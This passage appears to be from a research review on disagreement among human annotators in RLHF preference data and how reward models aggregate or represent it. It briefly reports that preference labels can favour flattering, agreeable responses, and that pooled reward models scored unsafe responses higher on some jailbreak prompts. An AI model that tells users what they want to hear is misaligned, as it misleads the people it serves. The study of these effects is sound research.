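This level of noise could make four annotators with identical tastes split on more than half of comparisons. Suppose all annotators have the same favourite in every comparison but pick it only 80% of the time. Each would then repeat a choice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, as in the study. Four of them would choose unanimously with probability $0.8^4 + 0.2^4 \approx 0.41$, and so would split on 59% of comparisons. The result is similar if the noise is concentrated in close calls. If 64% of comparisons are coin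 flips and the rest are certain, annotators still repeat 68% of their choices, and four of them split on 56% of comparisons.

MultiPref's 39% is lower than either figure, though it excludes splits in which every preference was slight. The memory study also counted a switch to "about the same" as a failure to repeat, which makes people look noisier than they would with only two options. So the number of splits alone can't rule out noise, but the calculation doesn't show that MultiPref's splits are noise.

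The 68% has an uncertainty range of roughly 57% to 79% if the 75 comparisons are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. The greater consistency of "much better" preferences could also be due to chance.

Larger studies of repeated choices would help, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that people rarely judge the same response twice in widely used preference datasets. The paper therefore searches PRISM for near-identical exchanges that the same person scored more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The typical annotator's rate was 56%, so people with many repeated pairs must have been unusually consistent.

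One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, meaning that the annotator had no real preference but had to enter a score. Another annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers suspect that this annotator formed a preference on the spot, since the answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the reader has in mind.

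Of 44 cases in which the prompt and response were exactly the same, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They had selected all 44 because the scores conflicted, so these figures describe the kinds of instability, not how common it is. Choices can also be stable when scores aren't, because someone can score two responses more harshly on a bad day and still prefer the same one.

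People judge some things more consistently than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings were highly stable. Similarity is probably easier to judge than helpfulness, because the annotator doesn't have to decide which qualities matter.

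Some errors probably come from how people read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* had 300 people judge 1,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, with three people judging each one. The text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it, so researchers could track what they read. People skipped the later parts of responses more often than the earlier parts. They reread something in about half of the trials, and those who reread a response tended to agree more with other annotators. Long reading paths between the prompt and the two responses were associated with lower agreement, probably because people go back and forth when they can't decide. These are correlations, but they suggest that both carelessness and real indecision contribute to disagreement.

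Annotators' written reasons can't reliably show whether a choice was a mistake or a matter of taste. In Wu's experiment, which secretly swapped some choices, one participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other response as their choice, and they praised it as "specific and accurate", though it calls Lucifer a planet. But the page showed only one response, so people may have forgotten which one they had picked, and failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that the original preference was random.

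Wu's participants also matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. HH-RLHF mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so some of the mismatch may come from people judging different qualities.

### Do experts agree more?

If missing knowledge causes many of the disagreements, experts should agree with each other more than with everyone else. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) tested this by having two experts judge the same responses as the site's visitors for a random sample of 160 votes. Each vote compared GPT-4-Turbo with one of two other models.

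| Agreement between | GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

The researchers say that visitors agreed less with the experts mostly because the visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This fits the Llama results, where the experts agreed with each other far more often than with visitors. In the GPT-3.5 comparisons, however, Expert 2 agreed with visitors slightly more than with Expert 1. Knowledge seems to explain some disagreement, but the experts still disagreed on 10–20% of comparisons. With only two experts, we can't tell whether they differed in taste or one of them was careless.

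MultiPref would allow a better test. It has both crowdworkers and experts, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that the experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field. But Zhang and colleagues pooled the two groups when they counted diverging preferences, so their figures don't show which group's members disagreed more with each other.

### Do people want different things?

Asking people directly also provides evidence of real differences in taste. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short statements that PRISM's participants, from 75 countries, had written about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common value, but only 49% of people mentioned it, and fewer than a quarter mentioned each of the others.

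Even people who asked for truthfulness meant different things. Some wanted cited sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Participants openly disagreed about whether a chatbot should behave like a human and how strict its safety restrictions should be. Many also distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do if asked. They can't express that distinction by choosing between two responses.

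The statements averaged 40 words, so they show what first came to people's minds rather than a considered list. Two people coding the same sample for values reached a kappa of only 0.49. What people say they want also may not predict which response they choose. Still, a written request for fewer restrictions is much less likely to be a mistake than a stray click is.

Vague criteria can make differences between annotators look like inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of three annotators, one who takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could answer the same way every time, so having them repeat their judgments wouldn't reveal the problem, though clearer instructions might remove it.

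Sometimes annotators disagree about which response is better even though they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. They give the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. An annotator forced to choose between these dates has to reject a defensible answer.

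Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had given the same number of approvals at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore reflects how lenient participants were overall and doesn't show that they agreed on which responses were acceptable. It does suggest that many responses are acceptable, and when they are, small differences of taste can decide a comparison.

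### Agreement can be wrong

Adding annotators helps when their mistakes are independent. If each has a 70% chance of picking the better response, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of eleven about 92%. But if everyone skips the last paragraph of a response, all eleven will miss an error there, and their agreement will look like strong evidence.

Shared biases can be large even when people are unaware of them. Wu cites an old experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by nearly four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Randomising the order corrects for position bias, but not for a bias toward something in the response itself.

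A bias toward flattery would be especially worrying, because it could teach chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this bias in three datasets. They took up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and scored how strongly each response endorsed it, from outright challenge to explicit agreement. Its judgments matched the majority of three human coders on 92% of 299 test cases.

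The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

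The bias toward agreement is weak overall, and much of it is appropriate because a good response should usually agree with a correct statement. The 23.4-point bias for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is worrying, since visitors often preferred the response that endorsed a view it should have challenged. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored disagreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited people from several countries to study differences in values. The two datasets also contain different responses, so the contrast between them may not come entirely from the annotators.

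HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena have only one label per comparison, so the study can't show several people agreeing on the same flattering response. But if most people in a group prefer flattering responses on some kind of claim, adding annotators from that group will make the majority more reliably wrong. Kappa would not reveal this, and might rise.

Annotators tend to share a bias toward longer responses, but those in Zhang and colleagues' sample also disagreed most about length. A majority vote can preserve this bias while discarding the preferences of annotators who wanted shorter responses.

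### What is an annotator's job?

Suppose a retest confirms that Annotator 4 in the photosynthesis example prefers the shorter answer. Whether the label is an error still depends on what the dataset's builders wanted from their annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of a population. The evidence can be about facts or about what a community thinks, and how builders should treat dissent depends on which kind they want.

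| Role | Who should annotate | Is agreement a useful check? | How to combine split labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to decide as the designers would | Yes | A single label is usually enough |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | A single label is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No | Keep the share on each side |
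| Speak for a population | A random, representative group | No | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

If annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment, Annotator 4 is wrong whenever the designers would have preferred the detailed answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers took roughly this view. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants' labels matched their own.

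Suppose three annotators prefer one explanation of photosynthesis and Annotator 4 prefers another because it is shorter. If the labels are meant to show which response is correct, Annotator 4's label is an error if the shorter response contains a false statement, whatever the annotator's taste for brevity. The same label is good evidence that some readers like short answers if the aim is to learn what readers like. In that case the four labels are a small sample of opinion, and deleting the dissenting one makes the estimate worse.

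When annotators speak for a population, their judgments are more like votes. Annotator 4 can be outvoted, but the designers shouldn't overrule the result because they disagree with it. Coyne argues that annotators have this authority only if the group is representative and the designers accept being bound by its decisions. Few preference datasets have a representative group. HelpSteer3-Preference doesn't, because most of its annotators for general comparisons came from three countries.

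Builders often mix these roles without saying so. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter annotators by agreement, which suggests they wanted independent evidence. But they also discussed hard cases with annotators in a shared chat channel, which pulls labels toward the researchers' views. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why agreement is often low, since some annotators may be guessing what the company wants while others say what they like.

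Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and choosing the annotators' role in each. Helpfulness, for example, includes correctness, on which knowledgeable annotators can give evidence, and tone, where Coyne thinks designers may reasonably impose their own style. Separate labels would handle the four sources of disagreement better than one overall label, because a missed fact and a taste for short answers would be recorded separately. They also cost more to collect, and someone still has to decide how much each part should count.

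A misclick is not evidence of what the population prefers, what is true, or what the designers want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* therefore argues that builders should test whether labels reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them, and suggests that showing annotators even a small set of items twice would help. The test has to catch inconsistent answers rather than unpopular ones, so an annotator who gives the same unpopular answer twice should pass.

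## What does a single reward score learn from annotators who disagree?

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on all annotators' pooled labels ranks responses by their average win rate in comparisons. It can therefore rank a response first even when most people prefer a particular alternative. The ranking also doesn't reflect how much each person cares. In tests, reward models favoured one response almost as firmly when annotators had split as when they had agreed.

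### Scores follow the average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the link to win rates. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. If $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$, and a prompt has $n$ responses, the average win rate of $a$ is

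$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted it in the 18th century.

Suppose a prompt has three responses. 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone chooses consistently, and all pairs are compared equally often. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B gets the highest score even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, which give these predictions:

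| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first response | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the errors cancel, so A's two predictions add up to 120%, the same total as its two actual shares. The totals match because, during training, each win raises a response's score and each loss lowers it. These changes balance only when the model predicts as many wins for a response as it actually had. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any set of opponents, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their win rates.

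*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. It describes the Borda count as favouring compromise. B wins in the example because nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. The classic criticism is that such a rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

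In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores ranked the options with the highest average value below many that everyone considered fairly good. Each option had a quality between 0 and 1, and everyone agreed on the value of options below 0.8. Above that, half of the choosers valued an option at twice its quality and the other half valued it at zero, so its average value still equaled its quality. These divisive options ranked low because they won only about half of their comparisons, and the learned scores closely followed the win rates.

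Pooling labels that annotators gave under different instructions, such as the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, has a similar effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the unsafe response higher on 3.7% of these prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so on 52.4%, and one trained on both did so on 25.1%. The model trained on both also predicted which response annotators found more helpful less accurately than the helpfulness model did (68.2% against 72.6%).

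### When does the result hold?

The proof assumes unlimited labels and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response to a prompt. A real reward model is trained on only one or two comparisons for most prompts and uses the same weights for all prompts. The Borda count is therefore the target of pooled training, but a trained model may not match it.

The win rates also depend on which responses people compare. In the example, if C, which is nobody's first choice, makes up less than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison, A scores highest instead of B. Halpern and colleagues point out that chatbots often generate many near-copies of the same answer, so the ranking can depend on how many copies are in the dataset. The dataset's builders influence this when they choose which models write the responses.

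Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's judgments vary independently around each response's average value, with the same distribution for every response, then ranking responses by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average value. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting these conditions, but a taste for short answers doesn't, because it predictably raises judgments of short responses and lowers judgments of long ones.

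Merging the labels before training changes the ranking rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that if developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, training ranks responses by how many pairs they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats both B and C, so A now comes first.

That assumes each majority label reflects the whole population, but most datasets have only a few annotators per comparison. In a group of three people drawn at random from this population, the majority will favour A over B 65% of the time. Over many prompts like this one, majority labels from groups of three would give A an average win rate of 0.65 and B one of 0.68, so B would still rank highest. With groups of five, A would have 0.68 and B 0.66, so A would rank highest. The number of annotators per comparison can therefore determine whether the compromise or the majority's favourite wins.

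### A mild majority can outweigh a strong minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A few need that information to afford college. A chatbot trained on all the users' pooled preferences learns to leave it out.

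The figures below are invented to show how this happens. They use ratings from 1 to 5:

| Annotators | Response with grant information | Response without it | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 from well-off families | 3 | 4 | Without, slightly better |
| 49 from low-income families | 5 | 1 | With, much better |
| Average rating | 3.98 | 2.53 | |

With 51 choices against 49, the regular Bradley–Terry loss gives the response without the grant information a lead of $\log(51/49) \approx 0.04$. Even with this small lead, best-of-$n$ selection would pick that response every time. A regression reward model learns the average ratings and reverses the order. The scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which counts each "much better" three times, also reverses it.

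More labels wouldn't solve the problem if they recorded only which response people chose. The same 51–49 split would appear if the low-income students cared as little about the information as everyone else, and leaving it out would then be reasonable. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses correctly by their average value from choices alone, even with unlimited data. Because of a similar limit, Whitfill and Slocum argue for asking people what they would pay for better responses.

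Giving more weight to strong preferences assumes that a rating of 5 means the same thing to everyone, and it gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda count can reward dishonesty too. In the three-response example, the 60% who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would then fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would rank first with 0.6. A paid annotator who sees one comparison at a time would struggle to do this, but an organised group voting on a public site might manage it.

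### Do the scores show that annotators split?

Ideally, a single-score reward model would at least give similar scores to two responses that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their study of diverging preferences by training Llama-3-8B reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the merged labels or every annotator's label. For each held-out comparison, they recorded the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave to the response it scored higher, where 0.5 means no preference.

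| Type of comparison | MultiPref, merged labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, merged labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
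| All comparisons | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on merged labels was slightly more confident about diverging comparisons than about those where annotators agreed. It was most confident when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Its confidence of 0.798 was too high for any diverging comparison, because at most three of the four annotators (0.75) can prefer the same response.

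Training on every label largely corrected the models' overconfidence. On MultiPref, the model trained on merged labels had an average confidence of 76% and matched about 66% of individual labels. With every label, both figures were about 65%. But confidence fell almost equally for comparisons where annotators agreed and those where they diverged, and the model still couldn't separate the two.

Using every label helps less than one might expect because the test comparisons are new, so the model has to score the responses from their text. In training, a two–two split pulls the predicted probability for that comparison towards 0.5. But if annotators usually prefer longer responses, the model will learn to score them higher, even on prompts where half of the annotators want a short answer. It could reduce the effect of length to allow for those prompts, but it would then be less confident where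 everyone wants the longer response.

The gap between two scores has to represent both how much better one response is and how many people think so. It seems to represent the first reasonably well, since the models were clearly less confident about ties, where the responses are probably similar. But people tend to split strongly over responses that differ in some obvious way, and that difference can produce a large score gap even though they disagree.

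The evidence is stronger for MultiPref than for HelpSteer2, where confidence was a few points lower when annotators diverged. Regression reward models trained on HelpSteer2's merged ratings also distinguished more between the two cases, with an average score gap of 0.81 points when annotators agreed and 0.71 when they diverged. But the gap rose to 0.83 when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Some of these groups contain only about 70 comparisons, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. All the models also started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Models that predict a spread of scores are meant to represent disagreement between annotators directly.

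Reinforcement learning can then make the policy choose a modestly preferred response almost every time. If training fully optimises the objective with penalty strength $\tau$, it multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one of two responses, giving that response a reward lead of $\log 1.5$, and the policy starts out equally likely to write either. After training, it writes the more popular response 60% of the time if $\tau = 1$ and 98% of the time if $\tau = 0.1$.

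### Is there a neutral way to pool labels?

Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators really want different things, training a reward model is no longer just statistical estimation. It also decides whose preferences count, usually without anyone stating the rule. The three-response example shows how much this can matter:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest average win rate | B |
| Majority vote on each pair | A |
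| Most first choices | A |
| Fewest last choices | B |
| Keep only unanimous comparisons | B beats C, and A is never compared |

None of these rules is neutral. Keeping only unanimous comparisons removes all the evidence about the response that 60% of annotators like best, even though it may look like the most cautious choice.

The losses from pooling are also uneven across groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled the rules behind different demographic groups' safety labels and compared them with the majority's labels. For most groups, the rules identified responses that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. They identified fewer such responses for Generation Z, women, white people and people with degrees, who were the largest groups in their categories. The labels concern safety, so the pattern may be weaker for helpfulness.

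Picking one winner can also make support look more uneven than it is. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the response in position A won on 57 of 107 prompts and the one in position C won on 14. But a majority of annotators found A acceptable on 79 prompts and C on 73. Some of A's wins may come from arbitrary tie-breaking, since the response in position B received more approvals in total than A (220 to 212) but won on only 36 prompts.

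A chatbot has to give some response even when annotators disagree. If everyone uses the same policy, someone who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift will get a single answer, whether short or long. Keeping every label in the dataset doesn't avoid the decision, because the developers still have to choose how training will use the labels. Refusing a request whenever any group thinks the chatbot should refuse is also a way to combine the groups' judgments, and it gives every group a veto.

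Developers can't avoid choosing, as this reply says, but that doesn't justify whichever rule their loss function happens to apply. They also have more options than the reply suggests. A chatbot can ask what the user wants, or give both dates for Malaysia's independence and explain the difference. Some disagreements, such as those Coyne would treat as evidence about facts, don't need a compromise.

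### Does the pooling rule change the chatbot?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared five ways of handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 chatbot responses to prompts about gender, with an average of about three ratings per response. They used the toxicity ratings, given on a five-point scale, to train seven language models with DPO, then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers.

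| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average and round | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

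Averaging complicates this conclusion because it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves one label per response and hides the disagreement. The benefit may have come from letting dissenters influence the label, whether or not the training data showed that people disagreed. For example, if two people rate a response 1 and a third rates it 5, the majority label is 1, but the average rounds to 2.

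The amount of data may also explain some of the differences. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, but merging them leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 responses. The unanimous set is much smaller, because annotators gave identical ratings to only about 15% of responses. Its small size could account for much of its poor result. It may also be why strict filtering did so badly here, when milder filtering that kept about 70% of comparisons had improved NVIDIA's reward models.

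How the researchers combined ratings seems to have mattered more than whose ratings they used. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of ratings from women and men, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The difference in toxicity score between keeping every rating and using the majority vote was 0.084, though some of that may come from the difference in data.

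The experiment measured toxicity rather than helpfulness and didn't test whether people in the minority liked the resulting chatbots better, so lower toxicity doesn't show that they were better represented. A rule that gives weight to a single person's complaint could easily make a chatbot less toxic without making it more useful to people who disagree about what a helpful answer looks like. The experiment also used DPO instead of a reward model.

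## How can a reward model represent how divided annotators are?

A reward model can represent a divided vote by predicting a spread of scores for each response, or by combining several scoring functions that may rank the responses differently. Models that predict a spread are somewhat better than single-score models at flagging divided comparisons, but they are far from reliable. The spread is also hard to interpret when the training data records only which response each annotator chose.

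### Soft labels

A soft label is the share of annotators who preferred one response. If three of four annotators prefer A, the soft label is $p = 0.75$. Writing $\Delta$ for A's score minus B's, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the same loss as training on the four labels separately, so the best score gap is again about 1.10. With soft labels, as with pooling, a divided vote therefore looks the same as a small difference in quality.

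Soft labels keep information that a majority label discards, which can improve calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives response A a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators prefer A about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bands by probability and averages the gap between the predicted and actual rates. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 if the annotator preferred A and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both, and always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

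Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley–Terry models of three sizes on MultiPref and tested them on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human preferences. Brier scores were between 0.234 and 0.248 with soft labels, and between 0.275 and 0.295 with majority labels, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Soft labels had no such advantage when the models were trained on HelpSteer2. Majority labels then did equally well in the smallest model and better in the largest.

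A soft label from a few people is also a rough estimate of the population's preference. If 75% of a population prefers A, four randomly chosen annotators will split three to one in favor of A only 42% of the time. They will all choose A 32% of the time and split evenly 21% of the time. Even a model that predicted the true share exactly would have an average squared error of 0.047 against such labels.

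### A mean and a spread for each response

The simplest distributional reward model outputs two numbers for each response, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. It assumes that a randomly chosen annotator's score for the response comes from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. If the scores for A and B are independent, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

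where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model of this kind using only the winner of each comparison. Zhang and colleagues also used ties and preference strength. They divided the possible score differences into five ranges, one for each label an annotator can give. The last two columns of the table below show what the model would predict for two responses with equal mean scores, assuming the scores are independent.

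| A's score minus B's | Label | Both spreads 0.2 | Both spreads 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | A significantly better | 0% | 14% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | A slightly better | 4% | 22% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | Tie | 92% | 28% |
| −1.5 to −0.5 | B slightly better | 4% | 22% |
| −1.5 or less | B significantly better | 0% | 14% |

The mean-variance model can distinguish a pair of responses that nearly everyone considers equal from one that people feel strongly about in opposite directions. A Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs a score gap of zero. Training the mean-variance model adjusts its means and spreads to bring the predicted share of annotators giving each label close to the actual share.

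Zhang and colleagues also allow the two scores to be correlated. Two nearly identical poems that some people love and others hate might each have a score with a spread of 2. If the scores were independent, their difference would have a spread of 2.8, and the model would predict strong preferences between the poems. A correlation of 0.9 reduces that spread to 0.9. They estimate the correlation from the share of annotators who called the comparison a tie, so they can use it only in training.

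### A probability for every rating

HelpSteer2 has several people's ratings of each response, so a reward model can learn the distribution of ratings directly. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 5 and ranks responses by their average predicted rating. To measure how divisive a response is, they multiply the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. A response predicted to get 30% of each scores 0.09, while one predicted to get only 3s scores zero, although both may average 3.

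The nine-digit model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* learns such a distribution without repeated ratings. If $p_A(i)$ is the probability it gives to digit $i$ for response A, its preference formula is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_A(i) \sum_{j<i} p_B(j)$$

The paper argues that these distributions can capture disagreement because they can have several peaks. Its calibration test doesn't check this, because it compares predicted quality levels with one verified level per response, not with a spread of human opinions. In that test, expected calibration error on RewardBench fell from 26.7% for the original language model to 10.6% after preference training and 5.2% with added quality labels.

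The formula also treats an annotator's ratings of the two responses as independent. This can give the wrong preference share, because the same two distributions of ratings can produce different shares. Suppose half of the annotators rate A 5 and half rate it 3, while half rate B 4 and half rate it 2. The formula predicts that 75% prefer A. But if the people who gave A a 5 gave B a 4, and the others gave A a 3 and B a 2, everyone prefers A. If the people who gave A a 5 gave B a 2, and the others gave A a 3 and B a 4, only half prefer A.

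### Can these models find divided comparisons?

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well reward models detect disagreement. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging comparison gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen non-diverging one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For single-score models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. For mean-variance models, they weighed the gap between the two means against the two spreads.

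| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, merged ratings | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all five labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
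| Distribution over ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-variance model trained on all five labels detected splits better than the single-score models without losing preference accuracy. The rating distribution did best on HelpSteer2, but its AUROC of 0.65 is modest. If 15% of comparisons are strongly split and the disagreement scores follow two bell curves of equal width, flagging the top 15% would catch about 28% of the split comparisons, compared with 15% for random flagging. With 500 test comparisons per dataset, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the rating distribution's lead over the mean-variance model could be due to chance.

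The single-score models have AUROCs below 0.5 on MultiPref because they tend to give strongly divided pairs large score gaps. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model had an AUROC of 0.400. Treating a large gap as the sign of disagreement would raise this to 0.600, close to the mean-variance model's 0.615. Part of the task on MultiPref may therefore be distinguishing divided pairs from ties, which a single score can already do. The same change on HelpSteer2 would give only about 0.52, so the extra outputs seem more useful there.

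A normal distribution has only one peak, so it fits poorly when half of annotators love a response and half dislike it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, found that 24% of the responses in HelpSteer2's individual annotations received both low and high helpfulness ratings. Their reward model uses diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. It starts with random numbers and removes noise in ten steps to produce a score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, whose distribution can take any shape.

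The evaluation compared the model's predicted distributions with the human ratings, using a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response. The main measure was Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the average distance between predicted and actual distributions was 0.80 rating points, against 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, the model also did better on this measure (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse than the baseline on two others.

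The predicted distribution had multiple peaks for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, 56% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. Multiple peaks are therefore weak evidence of disagreement. By these figures, a response with multiple peaks has about a 53% chance of having ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43% for all responses. A model can also predict multiple peaks because it is unsure how good a response is, even if people would agree.

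The practical gains were small. Penalising responses with uncertain scores, by subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's average score, improved best-of-$n$ selection by less than 0.4 points in every test. A policy trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, and one trained with a single-score model scored 73.6.

### The spread has no fixed unit

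Fang and colleagues prove that preferences alone can't determine the means and standard deviations. Multiplying them all by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the preference formula by ten, so the probability stays the same. For example, 76% of people are predicted to prefer A whether the means are 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1, or 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10.

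Annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so the multiplier can even differ from one prompt to the next. A predicted spread of 3 for an answer about necklaces and 1 for an answer about photosynthesis therefore doesn't show that people are more divided about necklaces. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this scaling problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance, so it can't represent different amounts of disagreement.

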